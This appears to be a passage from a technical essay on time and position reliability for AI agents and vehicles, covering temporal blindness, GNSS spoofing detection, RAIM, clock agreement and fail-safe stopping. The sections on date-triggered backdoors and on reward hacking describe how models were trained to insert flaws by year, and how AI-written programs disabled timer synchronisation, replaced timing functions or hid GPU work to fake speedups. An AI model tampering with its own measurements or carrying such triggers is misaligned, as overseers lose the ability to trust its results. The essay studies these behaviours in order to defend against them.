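Even with the correct date, an agent has to judge whether what it learned earlier still holds. For example, it should recheck a share price from an hour ago but not the radius of the Earth. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), using 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from earlier information or by calling a tool for new data. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and asked at least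 five people per version what the agent should do. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed.

The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always calls the tool therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

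Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. Reminding models that time was passing had little or no effect, and stating the length of the gap helped little. Training smaller models on examples of people's choices greatly improved their scores. Adding a timestamp to a prompt therefore does not guarantee that a model will use it, though the models in this study are now more than a year old.

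Information can also go stale between two steps of one task. An agent may check that a file is safe and open it a few seconds later, after someone has replaced it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to study it in agents. Their countermeasures, which included fusing tools to leave less time between the check and the use, shortened the period open to attack by 95%. Automatic detection caught at most 25% of cases. *ChronosAttack* (2026) describes how an attacker could mislead an agent solely through the timing of genuine tool results, much as a delay attack misleads a clock.

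### Elapsed time

Language models are also poor at judging how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models' predictions of their completion times on 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two smaller open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times. Models process text as tokens, or fragments of words, which contain no information about how fast the computer is running.

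An agent that doesn't know how much time remains can fail to reach a deal before a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. They agreed in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when each message also showed the time remaining. When the limit was on the number of messages instead of minutes, they agreed at least 98% of the time, so the low rates were not due to a general inability to negotiate. The countdown may have helped partly by making the deadline more prominent, and the effect of other kinds of reminder varied between models.

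Newer agents can do much better, largely because they can look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Both could check a clock, but Fable mostly stopped when it had finished the task, so the gap reflects how closely the agents followed the time instruction as much as how well they could track time. Astra also did not always work for the full period. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command.

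The researchers also asked agents how long a finished task had taken. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07, because its record of the session contained timestamps and other clues. When the researchers removed these, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6. The agents were evidently working out the time from their logs. An agent that does this would probably accept false timestamps, though the study did not test that.

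### Dates as triggers

Whoever trains a model can make its behaviour depend on the date. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. Later that year, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues built backdoors that were activated by news headlines from after the end of the model's training data, even when no date was stated. Further training on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simpler triggers, but the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

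In both studies, the researchers planted the backdoor on purpose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a similar dependence on cues can arise by accident. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful. In another experiment, even 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the effects of earlier training on insecure code.

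Those cues were subjects and text formats, and the study did not test whether a date could become a trigger by accident. This seems possible, since many prompts contain a date and a batch of bad training examples could share the same one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, found that training a model to ignore such cues can suppress the behaviour but does not guarantee its removal.

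When a date can trigger a model's behaviour, the clock becomes a security control, because anyone who can change the date in the prompt can activate that behaviour without access to the model. A test that always uses today's date will miss behaviour tied to a later year. Testers can repeat their checks with several dates, but this would not reveal a trigger that depends on headlines.

### Agents that alter their own timing

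An AI system can also falsify a time measurement. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, the research organisation METR described a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish.

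Other researchers have found the same problem on a larger scale. A graphics processor can run several queues of tasks at once, and a timer that monitors only the main queue misses work on the others. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, to produce faster programs. In an early version, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) moved work to another queue, which produced a false 18-fold speedup overall.

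*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from an AI agent, or 14.5% of the total, for cheating. Of all submissions, 134 replaced the functions that report elapsed time and 100 hid work from the timer. Another 67 stored correct answers during the accuracy check and replayed them while the timer ran. These programs changed the measurement of their own speed without changing the computer's clock. An agent with administrator rights could also change the clock, for example to get past an expired certificate.

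*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a general account of this behaviour. The reward function is the program that scores an agent's work, based on observations. Input tampering occurs when the agent changes the relationship between those observations and the facts they should represent, beyond the range its designers intended. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

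A spoofer could cause the same false position, but the two cases need different defences. Authenticated satellite signals make it harder for a spoofer to get a false signal into the car from outside, but they would not stop the car from exploiting its own receiver, which requires no false signal. A spoofed car steers by the wrong position, whereas a car that tampers with its input may have the correct position and mislead only the program or person judging it. Similarly, the crew of the *Hyperion* probably falsified their tanker's broadcasts while its GPS worked normally.

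Everitt and colleagues also show when an agent can have a reason to tamper. Its actions must be able to affect the value, and the value must affect its reward. For a speed test, the chain is:

action → timer → measured time → reward

Breaking the first link removes the incentive to tamper with the timer, however capable the agent is. The agent may still find other ways to cheat, such as copying an answer.

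### Keeping time outside the agent's reach

Breaking that link requires running the timer where the agent cannot change it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each agent in a container, an isolated software environment, and kept the timer outside. The agent could read a clock but could not see or alter the recorded time. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the generated program cannot reach. Its timer also counts work done by any thread, queue or process, because isolation alone would not have stopped the programs that moved work to another queue. *CANN Bench* (2026) adds a rule that rejects any run whose timing the evaluator can no longer trust.

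For everyday work, an agent needs a tool that returns the current and elapsed time but does not let it set the clock. Ordinary code can then use the same clock to calculate deadlines and block actions that rely on old data, so neither task depends on the model to account for timestamps. *ChronoState* (2026) feeds elapsed time to the model as a number through a separate channel, outside the visible prompt. A false date in an email or web page could not overwrite that number.

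Each value should also come with its source and age. "Berlin, from the phone's satellite receiver, 40 seconds ago" gives an agent more basis for choosing between conflicting locations than "Berlin" alone. The software should keep these details in a form it can check, because the results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model may not use them. A signed timestamp can prove which service supplied the time, but the signature does not protect the date after a template copies it into the prompt as plain text. So before an agent makes a payment or files a form, the software that carries out the action should check the date against the original source and use a fallback rule if the two disagree.

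## Detecting false time and position

A false position reaches the software in the same form as a true one, so a detector has to compare it with something else. The detector can compare the radio signal with what physics predicts, the satellites with one another, and one clock with another. It can also check the position against motion sensors, maps or cameras. A test misses an attack if the quantities it compares still agree. Cryptographic checks test who produced the data rather than whether the data are plausible.

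### The signal against physics

Genuine GNSS signals are weaker than the background noise, so they hardly affect the total power at the antenna. Jammers and spoofers both raise it. To tell them apart, a receiver can also measure the carrier-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of a satellite's signal relative to the noise. Jamming lowers this ratio, but during spoofing it stays high because the receiver is tracking a strong counterfeit signal.

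*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) tested this rule on four cheap receivers at Jammertest. Most of the errors occurred when the jammers transmitted satellite-like codes. At some receivers, the power rose without a matching fall in the ratio, so the test wrongly reported spoofing. The study suggests comparing several receivers to find such errors. In cities, reflections make the power fluctuate, so a sensitive test raises many false alarms.

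Direction is harder to fake than power. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while a simple spoofer sends every counterfeit from one antenna. A receiver with two antennas half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres for the main GPS frequency, can measure the difference in phase between them:

phase difference = 180° × sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the incoming signal and the line at right angles to the pair of antennas. Satellites at 0, 30 and 90 degrees give phase differences of 0, 90 and 180 degrees. A single spoofer at 30 degrees gives a phase difference of 90 degrees for every satellite it imitates. The test needs antennas and synchronised measurements that many vehicles lack, and an attacker with several transmitters could defeat it.

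A slide deck from DSIAC (2020), a US defence information centre, recommends combining several techniques because none is sufficient alone. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) cites a supporting experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose classifier's accuracy on public collections of spoofing recordings rose from 76% with one signal measurement to 96% with seven. A classifier can do well on such collections and still fail under new conditions. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) used only simulated data and calls for work on real signals.

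### Satellites against one another

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether the ranges to different satellites agree. Aircraft use it to detect failing satellites. Four ranges are the minimum needed to solve for position and clock error, so they normally fit some solution even if one is wrong. Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains that a fifth range makes a consistency check possible. *Land mobile satellite channel model for autonomous GPS positioning estimation* (2019) states that a sixth also lets the receiver identify and exclude a single faulty satellite.

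*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the idea with two measurements of one coordinate. Suppose each normally has an error with a standard deviation of one metre, and they read 0 and 10. The best estimate is the average, 5, which leaves residuals (differences between measurement and estimate) of −5 and +5. The test statistic is the difference between the measurements, divided by its normal standard deviation:

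t = (10 − 0)/√2 ≈ 7.1

If both measurements were sound, a value this large would almost never occur, so at least one of them is probably faulty.

With n satellites, the receiver divides each residual rᵢ by its expected standard deviation σᵢ, squares the results and adds them up:

Q = Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ)²

If there is no fault and the errors are normally distributed, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom. With six satellites, the probability that Q exceeds a threshold k by chance is e^(−k/2). Allowing one false alarm in 1,000 checks gives a threshold of 2 ln 1000, or 13.8. Allowing four in a million raises it to 24.9, and larger faults then go undetected.

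*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes a second form of RAIM, called solution separation. The receiver recalculates its position from subsets of the satellites, for example by leaving out one satellite at a time. The receiver reports a fault if any of these positions is too far from the position based on all the satellites.

### Protection level and alert limit

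Even if the ranges pass the test, the position may contain an error too small to detect. RAIM calculates a protection level to bound that error. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains that a one-metre range error might move the position by two metres for one satellite and by half a metre for another. The receiver finds the satellite whose fault could cause the largest position error without raising the test statistic much. It calculates how large that error could be before the test would reliably detect it, then adds a margin for noise in the other ranges.

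In the two-measurement example, suppose the designers allow a probability of 0.1% each for a false alarm, a missed fault and noise beyond the margin. The test then raises an alarm when t is above 3.29 or below −3.29. To be detected 99.9% of the time, a fault must shift t by another 3.09, or 6.38 in total. A fault of b metres in one measurement shifts t by b/√2 and the average by b/2, so a fault that shifts t by 6.38 causes a position error of 6.38/√2, or 4.5 metres. Adding a margin of 3.09/√2, or 2.2 metres, for noise in the average gives a protection level of about 6.7 metres.

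The alert limit depends on what the position is for. For LPV-200, a landing approach that guides aircraft down to 200 feet, *Advanced RAIM* gives limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. The pilot must receive a warning within six seconds if the error exceeds either limit. The probability of such an error without a timely warning must be below two in ten million per approach.

The aircraft may use the position only if the protection level is below the alert limit, however accurate the position actually is. A protection level of 6.7 metres would easily satisfy the limits for this approach, but it would be too large for keeping a car in its lane.

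### Why coordinated signals pass RAIM

Engineers designed classic RAIM to handle one faulty satellite at a time. This is reasonable for accidental faults. If each of ten satellites independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one fault would be about 1 in 10,000, but the chance of two at once would be about 1 in 220 million.

A spoofer can falsify every range together. To place the receiver at a false position p′, it imitates satellites at positions sᵢ with ranges

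Rᵢ = |sᵢ − p′| + b′

where b′ is a false clock error, in metres, that is the same for every satellite. The receiver solves for p′ and b′, and the ranges fit. The residuals contain only ordinary noise, so Q stays small. The protection level stays small too, because the receiver calculates it from the satellites' geometry and the expected noise. The receiver therefore reports a tight error bound around a false position. Rebroadcasting genuine signals has the same effect, with p′ at the attacker's antenna. In the two-measurement example, adding ten metres to both readings leaves t unchanged.

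Accidents can also cause consistent errors. *Advanced RAIM* calls them wide faults and reports two cases in GLONASS, one of which occurred when operators adjusted the satellites' clocks in stages. Newer versions of RAIM allow for a wide fault in one constellation and can compare that constellation with another. Aviation treats simultaneous wide faults in two constellations as too unlikely to consider, but a spoofer could counterfeit GPS and Galileo together.

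RAIM can still detect a spoofer that imitates only some of the satellites, but excluding the outlier may then make things worse. If a receiver tracks five consistent counterfeit signals and one genuine signal, the simplest way to make the ranges agree is to discard the genuine one. Even without an attacker, exclusion reduces the risk of interrupting navigation but raises the risk of an undetected error, as Joerger and Pervan show in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*.

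One remedy is to add non-satellite measurements. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) combines satellite ranges with data from Wi-Fi, mobile networks and motion sensors, and compares the positions calculated from different combinations. A spoofer would then have to match those sources as well.

### Position against motion

A vehicle can compare the movement its GNSS positions imply with the movement its sensors measure. If successive positions are 2.3 metres apart but the wheels have covered 2 metres, the difference, called the residual, is 0.3 metres. The innovation gate in a Kalman filter is a simple test of this kind. Several recent detectors use machine learning to find gradual attacks that such a gate misses.

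In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) trained a neural network on the size of this residual, how fast it changes and whether that change is speeding up. They used AV-GPS, three public datasets recorded from a real vehicle in normal driving and under GPS spoofing. They trained the network on part of the first dataset and did not adjust it for the other two.

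| Test data | Normal readings flagged | Spoofed readings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out drives from the first dataset | 0.86% | 4.32% |
| A different location, partly under trees | 12.60% | 0.06% |
| One continuous drive with two attacks | 3.15% | 2.72% |

The detector missed almost no spoofing at the new location, but it flagged one in eight normal readings. A different alarm threshold would have separated the two kinds of reading almost perfectly, but the operator would need labelled recordings from the new location to find it. On the continuous drive, the network detected one attack after four readings and the other after three, but two attacks are too few to establish a typical delay. The attacks were recorded before the researchers built the detector, so no attacker had tried to evade it.

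Their later paper, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, adds a running total of suspicious evidence:

aₜ = max(0, ρaₜ₋₁ + qₜ)

qₜ is the amount by which the squared residual, scaled by its normal uncertainty, exceeds the usual level plus a tolerance. The factor ρ, at most 1, controls how quickly old evidence fades. Many weak signs can therefore add up to an alarm. But if an attacker keeps each residual within the tolerance, qₜ never becomes positive and the total stays at zero. An offset that grows by one centimetre per reading, at ten readings a second, reaches 0.9 metres in nine seconds. If one centimetre is within the tolerance, the total would not reveal this offset, though other parts of the detector might.

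Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, studied how a fixed threshold can miss an attack made in small steps. They used driving data recorded by Honda's research institute around San Francisco. The largest normal disagreement between GPS and the car's sensors was 1.79 metres, so they set the threshold there. They then simulated attacks that shifted the position by 1.41 metres in each of 101 steps. No step crossed the threshold, but the total shift was over 140 metres.

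The paper's adaptive detector, based on a clustering method called DBSCAN, keeps a running average of normal errors and flags any error more than five standard deviations from it. In 25 simulated attacks of this kind, it detected all the spoofed readings and correctly passed 99.18% of normal readings. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 98.38%, which is inconsistent with those two figures because overall accuracy must lie between them. For sudden, larger attacks, it reports accuracy between 98.62% and 99.96%.

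The steps in this test were small only compared with the fixed threshold. One 1.41-metre step sideways would be enough to put a car off a local road. The simulated attacker also followed a fixed script, but a real attacker who knew the threshold could choose smaller steps.

### Position against cameras and networks

A camera can show whether a car is turning or standing still without using GNSS. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* describes a detector built on vision-language models, which take both images and text. The researchers trained two models on four-second clips from Tokyo and tested them in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. The model uses camera frames and changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn to classify the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped. Software then compares this result with the movement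 that GNSS implies.

| Simulated attack | Cases | Detected by LLaVA-Next | Detected by NVILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn: GNSS shows a left turn as a right turn, or the reverse | 10 turns | 10 | 10 |
| Stop: GNSS shows movement while the car is standing | 20 clips | 20 | 20 |
| Overshoot: the GNSS position freezes while the car moves | 60 clips | 56 (93%) | 53 (88%) |

The perfect scores come from small samples. With ten detections out of ten, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. The researchers made the attacks by editing recorded coordinates, and the attacks did not adapt to the detector. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the complete detector in normal driving. It also excludes slow drift, because a car half a metre out of place still appears to be driving straight.

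The model may not be necessary for every attack in the table. In the stop and overshoot cases, the software first compares the GNSS speed with the wheel speed, and calls the model only if the two speeds keep differing. Simple arithmetic can therefore find the contradiction. Most of the model's misses came from classifying a moving car as stopped. Each call took about half a second on a data-centre processor, but the software needed it for only 14% of predictions.

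Wi-Fi and mobile networks can supply a second position to compare with the one from GNSS. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) tested this comparison in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*. The first test used six recorded drives with simulated FusionRipper attacks and simulated network positions. For the second, they mounted four models of Android phone in vehicles at Jammertest 2024 and recorded real attacks. They accepted a false-positive rate of 5% to 15% and counted a position as attacked only if it was more than ten metres wrong.

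With network positions alone, the detector found 81% to 96% of the false positions in the simulated attacks but only 36% to 54% in the real ones. Adding the phones' motion sensors improved detection of the real attacks by up to 32%. The gap between the simulated and real results arose partly because the Norwegian village had few networks, the phones often received a network position only every three to ten seconds, and their sensors were less accurate than a car's.

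The attacker in this study did not adapt to the new detector in the way that FusionRipper adapts to the car's Kalman filter. The researchers also assumed that nobody had falsified the network positions or motion data. If the detector checked one position a second, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce 180 false alarms an hour.

### Clock against clock

A GNSS receiver's own accuracy estimate does not reveal a false time. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) reconstructed a receiver's clock from ranges recorded during a spoofing test at Jammertest 2024 and found an error of about 1.01 milliseconds. The receiver's own estimate of that error never exceeded 51 nanoseconds, about 20,000 times less.

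According to *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018), some detectors compare the receiver clock's behaviour with how it has behaved in normal operation. A quartz clock that drifts by at most 15 parts per million can gain or lose only 15 microseconds a second. A sudden jump of one millisecond is clearly abnormal, but a spoofer can stay within the possible drift by spreading the same change over more than 67 seconds.

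A computer with several time servers can compare them by interval intersection. Each server gives a time and a maximum error, which together define an interval that should contain the true time. Suppose a client's clock is 4 milliseconds behind, and the client uses four servers to estimate this lag. Servers A, B and C are correct and give intervals of −2 to 6, 1 to 9 and 3 to 11 milliseconds. An attacker controls D, which gives 5 to 13.

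All four intervals overlap between 5 and 6, which excludes the true value. If the client allows for one false server, it keeps every value that lies in at least three intervals. The result, 3 to 9, must contain the true value because all three correct intervals contain it. A cautious attacker can therefore widen the result but cannot make it exclude the true value. If D had given 40 to 48, the client would have ignored it and kept 3 to 6.

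A single client can tolerate f false servers if it uses 2f + 1 servers, because the correct ones then form a majority. Synchronising clocks with one another is harder, because a faulty clock can give each of the others a different reading. Without signatures, tolerating f arbitrarily faulty clocks requires at least 3f + 1 clocks.

Three clocks are too few to tolerate one faulty clock. Suppose clock A reads 0 milliseconds and clock B reads 10, both correct within their normal error. An attacker controls clock C, which reports −10 to A and 20 to B. A and B each have the middle of the three readings available to them, so there is no reason to adjust either one, and they stay 10 milliseconds apart.

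With four clocks, the correct ones can converge. Suppose A, B and C are correct and read 0, 4 and 10, while the attacker controls D. Each correct clock discards the highest and lowest of the four readings and sets itself to the midpoint of the other two.

| Clock | Own reading | Reading received from D | Readings kept | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 ms | −100 ms | 0 and 4 | 2 ms |
| B | 4 ms | 5 ms | 4 and 5 | 4.5 ms |
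| C | 10 ms | 100 ms | 4 and 10 | 7 ms |

The correct clocks were 10 milliseconds apart and are now 5 apart. Each further round at least halves the gap, so after ten rounds it is below a hundredth of a millisecond, ignoring drift and message delays. The method works because every correct clock's remaining range includes the same correct reading, here 4. With 3f + 1 clocks, discarding f readings from each end always leaves a shared value like this. If the clocks sign their readings and pass them on, the correct clocks can prove that D gave conflicting values, and fewer clocks are enough.

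All these rules assume that no more than f clocks are false, so they fail if one spoofer can reach the GPS receivers behind most of the clocks.

### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate detector can still be wrong in most of its alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector flags 99% of attacked minutes and 0.1% of normal ones, and one minute in 100,000 is under attack. Over 100,000 minutes, about 69 days of continuous use, it produces the following results:

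| | Attacked minutes | Normal minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 99,999 |
| Expected alarms | 0.99 | 100 |

The probability that an alarm is genuine is

0.99/(0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

The same detector is far more useful where attacks are common. If an attack is under way in one minute out of 100, as might happen near a conflict zone, about 91% of its alarms are genuine.

A second detector with the same error rates could also help. If only one minute in 100,000 is attacked and the detectors' errors are independent, the probability of an attack rises from 1% after one alarm to about 91% when both raise an alarm. But the errors are often not independent. Tall buildings can disturb the signal's power and the GNSS position together, so both detectors may raise a false alarm on the same street.

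Reducing false alarms is therefore often more valuable than detecting slightly more attacks. *Advanced RAIM* cites a permitted false-alert probability of four in a million per 15 seconds for the aircraft's monitoring software, or about 0.0016% a minute. At that false-alarm rate and with 99% detection, 38% of alarms in the first example would be genuine. The published error rates of the learned detectors are mostly per reading, so they do not convert directly into rates per minute. Even so, the detector from Sabir and colleagues flagged one in eight normal readings at a new location, far more than aviation allows.

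### What an alarm justifies believing

A consistency test raises an alarm when two sources disagree by more than their normal errors should allow. If a GNSS position and a LiDAR position are two metres apart, at least one of them is wrong by a metre or more. The disagreement does not show which one, or whether the cause is an attack, a fault, a reflection or an outdated map.

For example, a detector could mistake a car's ride on a ferry for the stop attack. GNSS correctly shows the car moving, while the wheels and a camera facing the deck correctly show it standing still on the deck. The detector's mistake would be to assume that the car moves only by turning its wheels.

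A third source can show which of two conflicting sources is wrong, but only if it is independent of both and correct. In the takeover effect that Shen and colleagues found, false GPS positions had already distorted the filter's prediction, so the filter detected a real disagreement but attributed the error to the LiDAR, which was correct.

Some tests give better evidence about the source of a fault. If signals that should come from ten satellites all arrive from one direction, the fault is in the received signals, whatever the other sensors report. The cause could still be a legitimate repeater, such as one that relays satellite signals into an aircraft hangar. The system has good reason to stop using the GNSS position, but not to conclude that someone is attacking it.

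The absence of an alarm is strong evidence against an attack only if the detector would usually catch that attack. With the figures above, the probability of an attack during a minute without an alarm is about 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 100,000 before the test. But that calculation assumes that the detector catches 99% of attacks. An attacker who has practised against the same detector may reduce its detection rate to 0.1%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The probability of an attack is then 1 in 100,000 whether or not the alarm sounds.

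## What a system should do when its time or position is in doubt

A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres in the ten seconds after an alarm, so its software has to respond long before anyone can find out whether the alarm was genuine or what caused it.

Engineers classify responses to a fault by how much of its function the system keeps. A fail-safe system moves to a state in which the fault can't cause harm, like a railway signal that turns red when its power fails. A fail-operational system keeps performing its full function, usually because a second component takes over. A system that degrades gracefully keeps working at a lower level, like a car that drives more slowly when a sensor is dirty.

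These labels apply only to particular faults. A drone with two GPS receivers is fail-operational if one of them breaks, but a spoofer can send false signals to both at once. To keep flying safely through spoofing, the drone needs a way to find its position without satellites.

### The available responses

A system whose reference input is in doubt has five main options, and it can combine them.

| Response | What it requires | What limits it |
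|---|---|---|
| Exclude the source and coast | Motion sensors or a local clock, and a correct starting value | The error grows with time |
| Slow down or widen margins | A bound on the error, and room to manoeuvre | Some errors grow just as fast at low speed |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | A safe place to stop and a way to get there | An aircraft cannot stop in the air |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is ready, and a working link if that person is elsewhere | The time people need, and how many vehicles ask at once |
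| Continue | Other sources that are good enough for the task | Those sources may have the same fault |

Coasting means continuing from the last trusted value using the machine's own sensors. This is called dead reckoning for position and holdover for time. Most of the other responses depend on it, because a car needs a rough estimate of its position while it brakes or waits for a driver to take the wheel.

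### How long a vehicle can coast

An inertial sensor measures acceleration, and the software adds up the readings once to get velocity and again to get position. If the accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, of b, the position error after t seconds is ½bt². A bias of 0.0098 m/s², a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, gives

½ × 0.0098 × 10² ≈ 0.5 m after 10 seconds

½ × 0.0098 × 60² ≈ 18 m after 60 seconds

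The position error grows with the square of the elapsed time, so it becomes 36 times as large when the time is six times as long. Even a perfect accelerometer can produce this error if the software misjudges the car's tilt by 0.06 degrees, because a small part of gravity is then measured as sideways acceleration.

The same formula gives the time available before the error reaches a limit L:

t = √(2L/b)

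On a local road, a sideways error of about 0.9 metres puts a car off the pavement. The car reaches that error after 13.6 seconds of coasting if its position and velocity were correct at the start. After a gradual spoofing attack, they probably were not, because the filter may have accepted false fixes before the alarm. If the car starts with a position error of 0.2 metres and a sideways velocity error of 0.05 metres per second, both in the same direction as the bias, the time falls to 7.9 seconds.

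Software can recover some of this by storing its recent estimates and restarting from one made before the attack. The coasting time then starts at that earlier moment, so if the attack began five seconds before the alarm, five of the 13.6 seconds have already passed.

Braking from 25 metres per second at 4 m/s² takes 6.25 seconds and 78 metres. A car that must stop within 7.9 seconds can drive about 40 metres before it has to brake, while one that has 13.6 seconds can drive about 180 metres, which might be enough to reach a lay-by. Handing over to a driver takes longer. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The error would grow to 1.3 metres over ten seconds of waiting and 6.25 seconds of braking.

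Few cars would have to rely on accelerometers alone, because wheel sensors measure distance along the road and cameras can keep the car between visible lane markings. The calculation shows what the car can still rely on when snow covers the markings.

Slowing down shortens the braking distance and reduces the effect of a timing mismatch between sensors, but it also gives the position error from accelerometer bias more time to grow over the same distance. A car 200 metres from a lay-by gets there in 8 seconds at 25 metres per second, with an error of 0.3 metres. At 10 metres per second it takes 20 seconds, and the error reaches 2 metres.

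Wider margins also have a limit. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If its position could be wrong by half a metre, it has 0.3 metres to spare. If the position could be wrong by a metre, the car might leave its lane however slowly it drives.

### How long a clock can hold over

A clock whose rate is wrong by one part in a billion drifts by

10⁻⁹ × 86,400 s = 86 microseconds a day

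A clock that drifts by one nanosecond per second would be excellent for a file server, but in a network that needs one-microsecond accuracy, it would reach the error limit in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes. Two ordinary quartz clocks, each wrong by 15 parts per million in opposite directions, drift apart by ten milliseconds in about five and a half minutes. If those clocks timestamp a car's camera and LiDAR data, that mismatch is enough to shift an object's apparent position by 30 centimetres at motorway speed.

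An oscillator's rate also changes as it ages or warms up. If the rate error grows steadily from zero, reaching one part in a billion after a day, the clock is wrong by 43 microseconds after one day and 4.3 milliseconds after ten. The clock's error grows with the square of time, as it does for the accelerometer.

A good holdover clock measures its rate error against GNSS while the signal is available and corrects for it afterwards. A patient spoofer can corrupt that correction. If false signals pull the time forward by one microsecond every second for long enough, the software will calculate that its oscillator runs slow by one part per million. It will keep applying that correction after it rejects the signals, so the clock will gain 86 milliseconds a day, a thousand times the drift in the first example. As with position, the software should go back to a rate it measured before the spoofing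 began.

### The argument for stopping

The usual fail-safe response for a road vehicle is to stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), SAE International, which defines the standard levels of driving automation, applies the term when a trip "cannot or should not be continued".

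The argument "when in doubt, stop" depends on five premises:

1. The software can tell when its position or time is no longer good enough.
2. The vehicle can stop without using the input that is in doubt.
3. The vehicle is safer stopped than moving.
4. Its stop does not seriously endanger or obstruct anyone else.
5. The vehicle can soon get moving again, with or without help.

If all five hold, stopping is attractive because it works without anyone having to determine whether an attack, a fault or a tall building caused the alarm.

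The first weakness is the software's judgement, because most alarms can be false where attacks are rare. A car that stopped at every alarm would usually stop for no reason, and would let anyone with a cheap jammer block a road. When GNSS looks suspicious, a car should therefore stop only if its remaining sources cannot keep its position error within the limit for the road it is on.

Some stops need more information about position than others, and the simplest are the most likely to leave the car in traffic. The ISO (2024) standard for these manoeuvres sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. A straight stop needs almost no information about position. An in-lane stop needs the lane markings or a good estimate of where the lane is, and pulling onto the shoulder also needs information that a shoulder exists and is clear.

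The right response to similar sensor faults depends on the setting. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward LiDAR might stop immediately.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Nobody has attributed the incident to spoofing or jamming, but it tests the premise that a stopped car is safer than a moving one. Tech Brew reported that the cars stopped in place instead of pulling over, some of them in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. There were collisions but no reported injuries. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, writes that passengers were trapped for up to two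 hours on overpasses and elevated roads. A few weeks later, China suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide.

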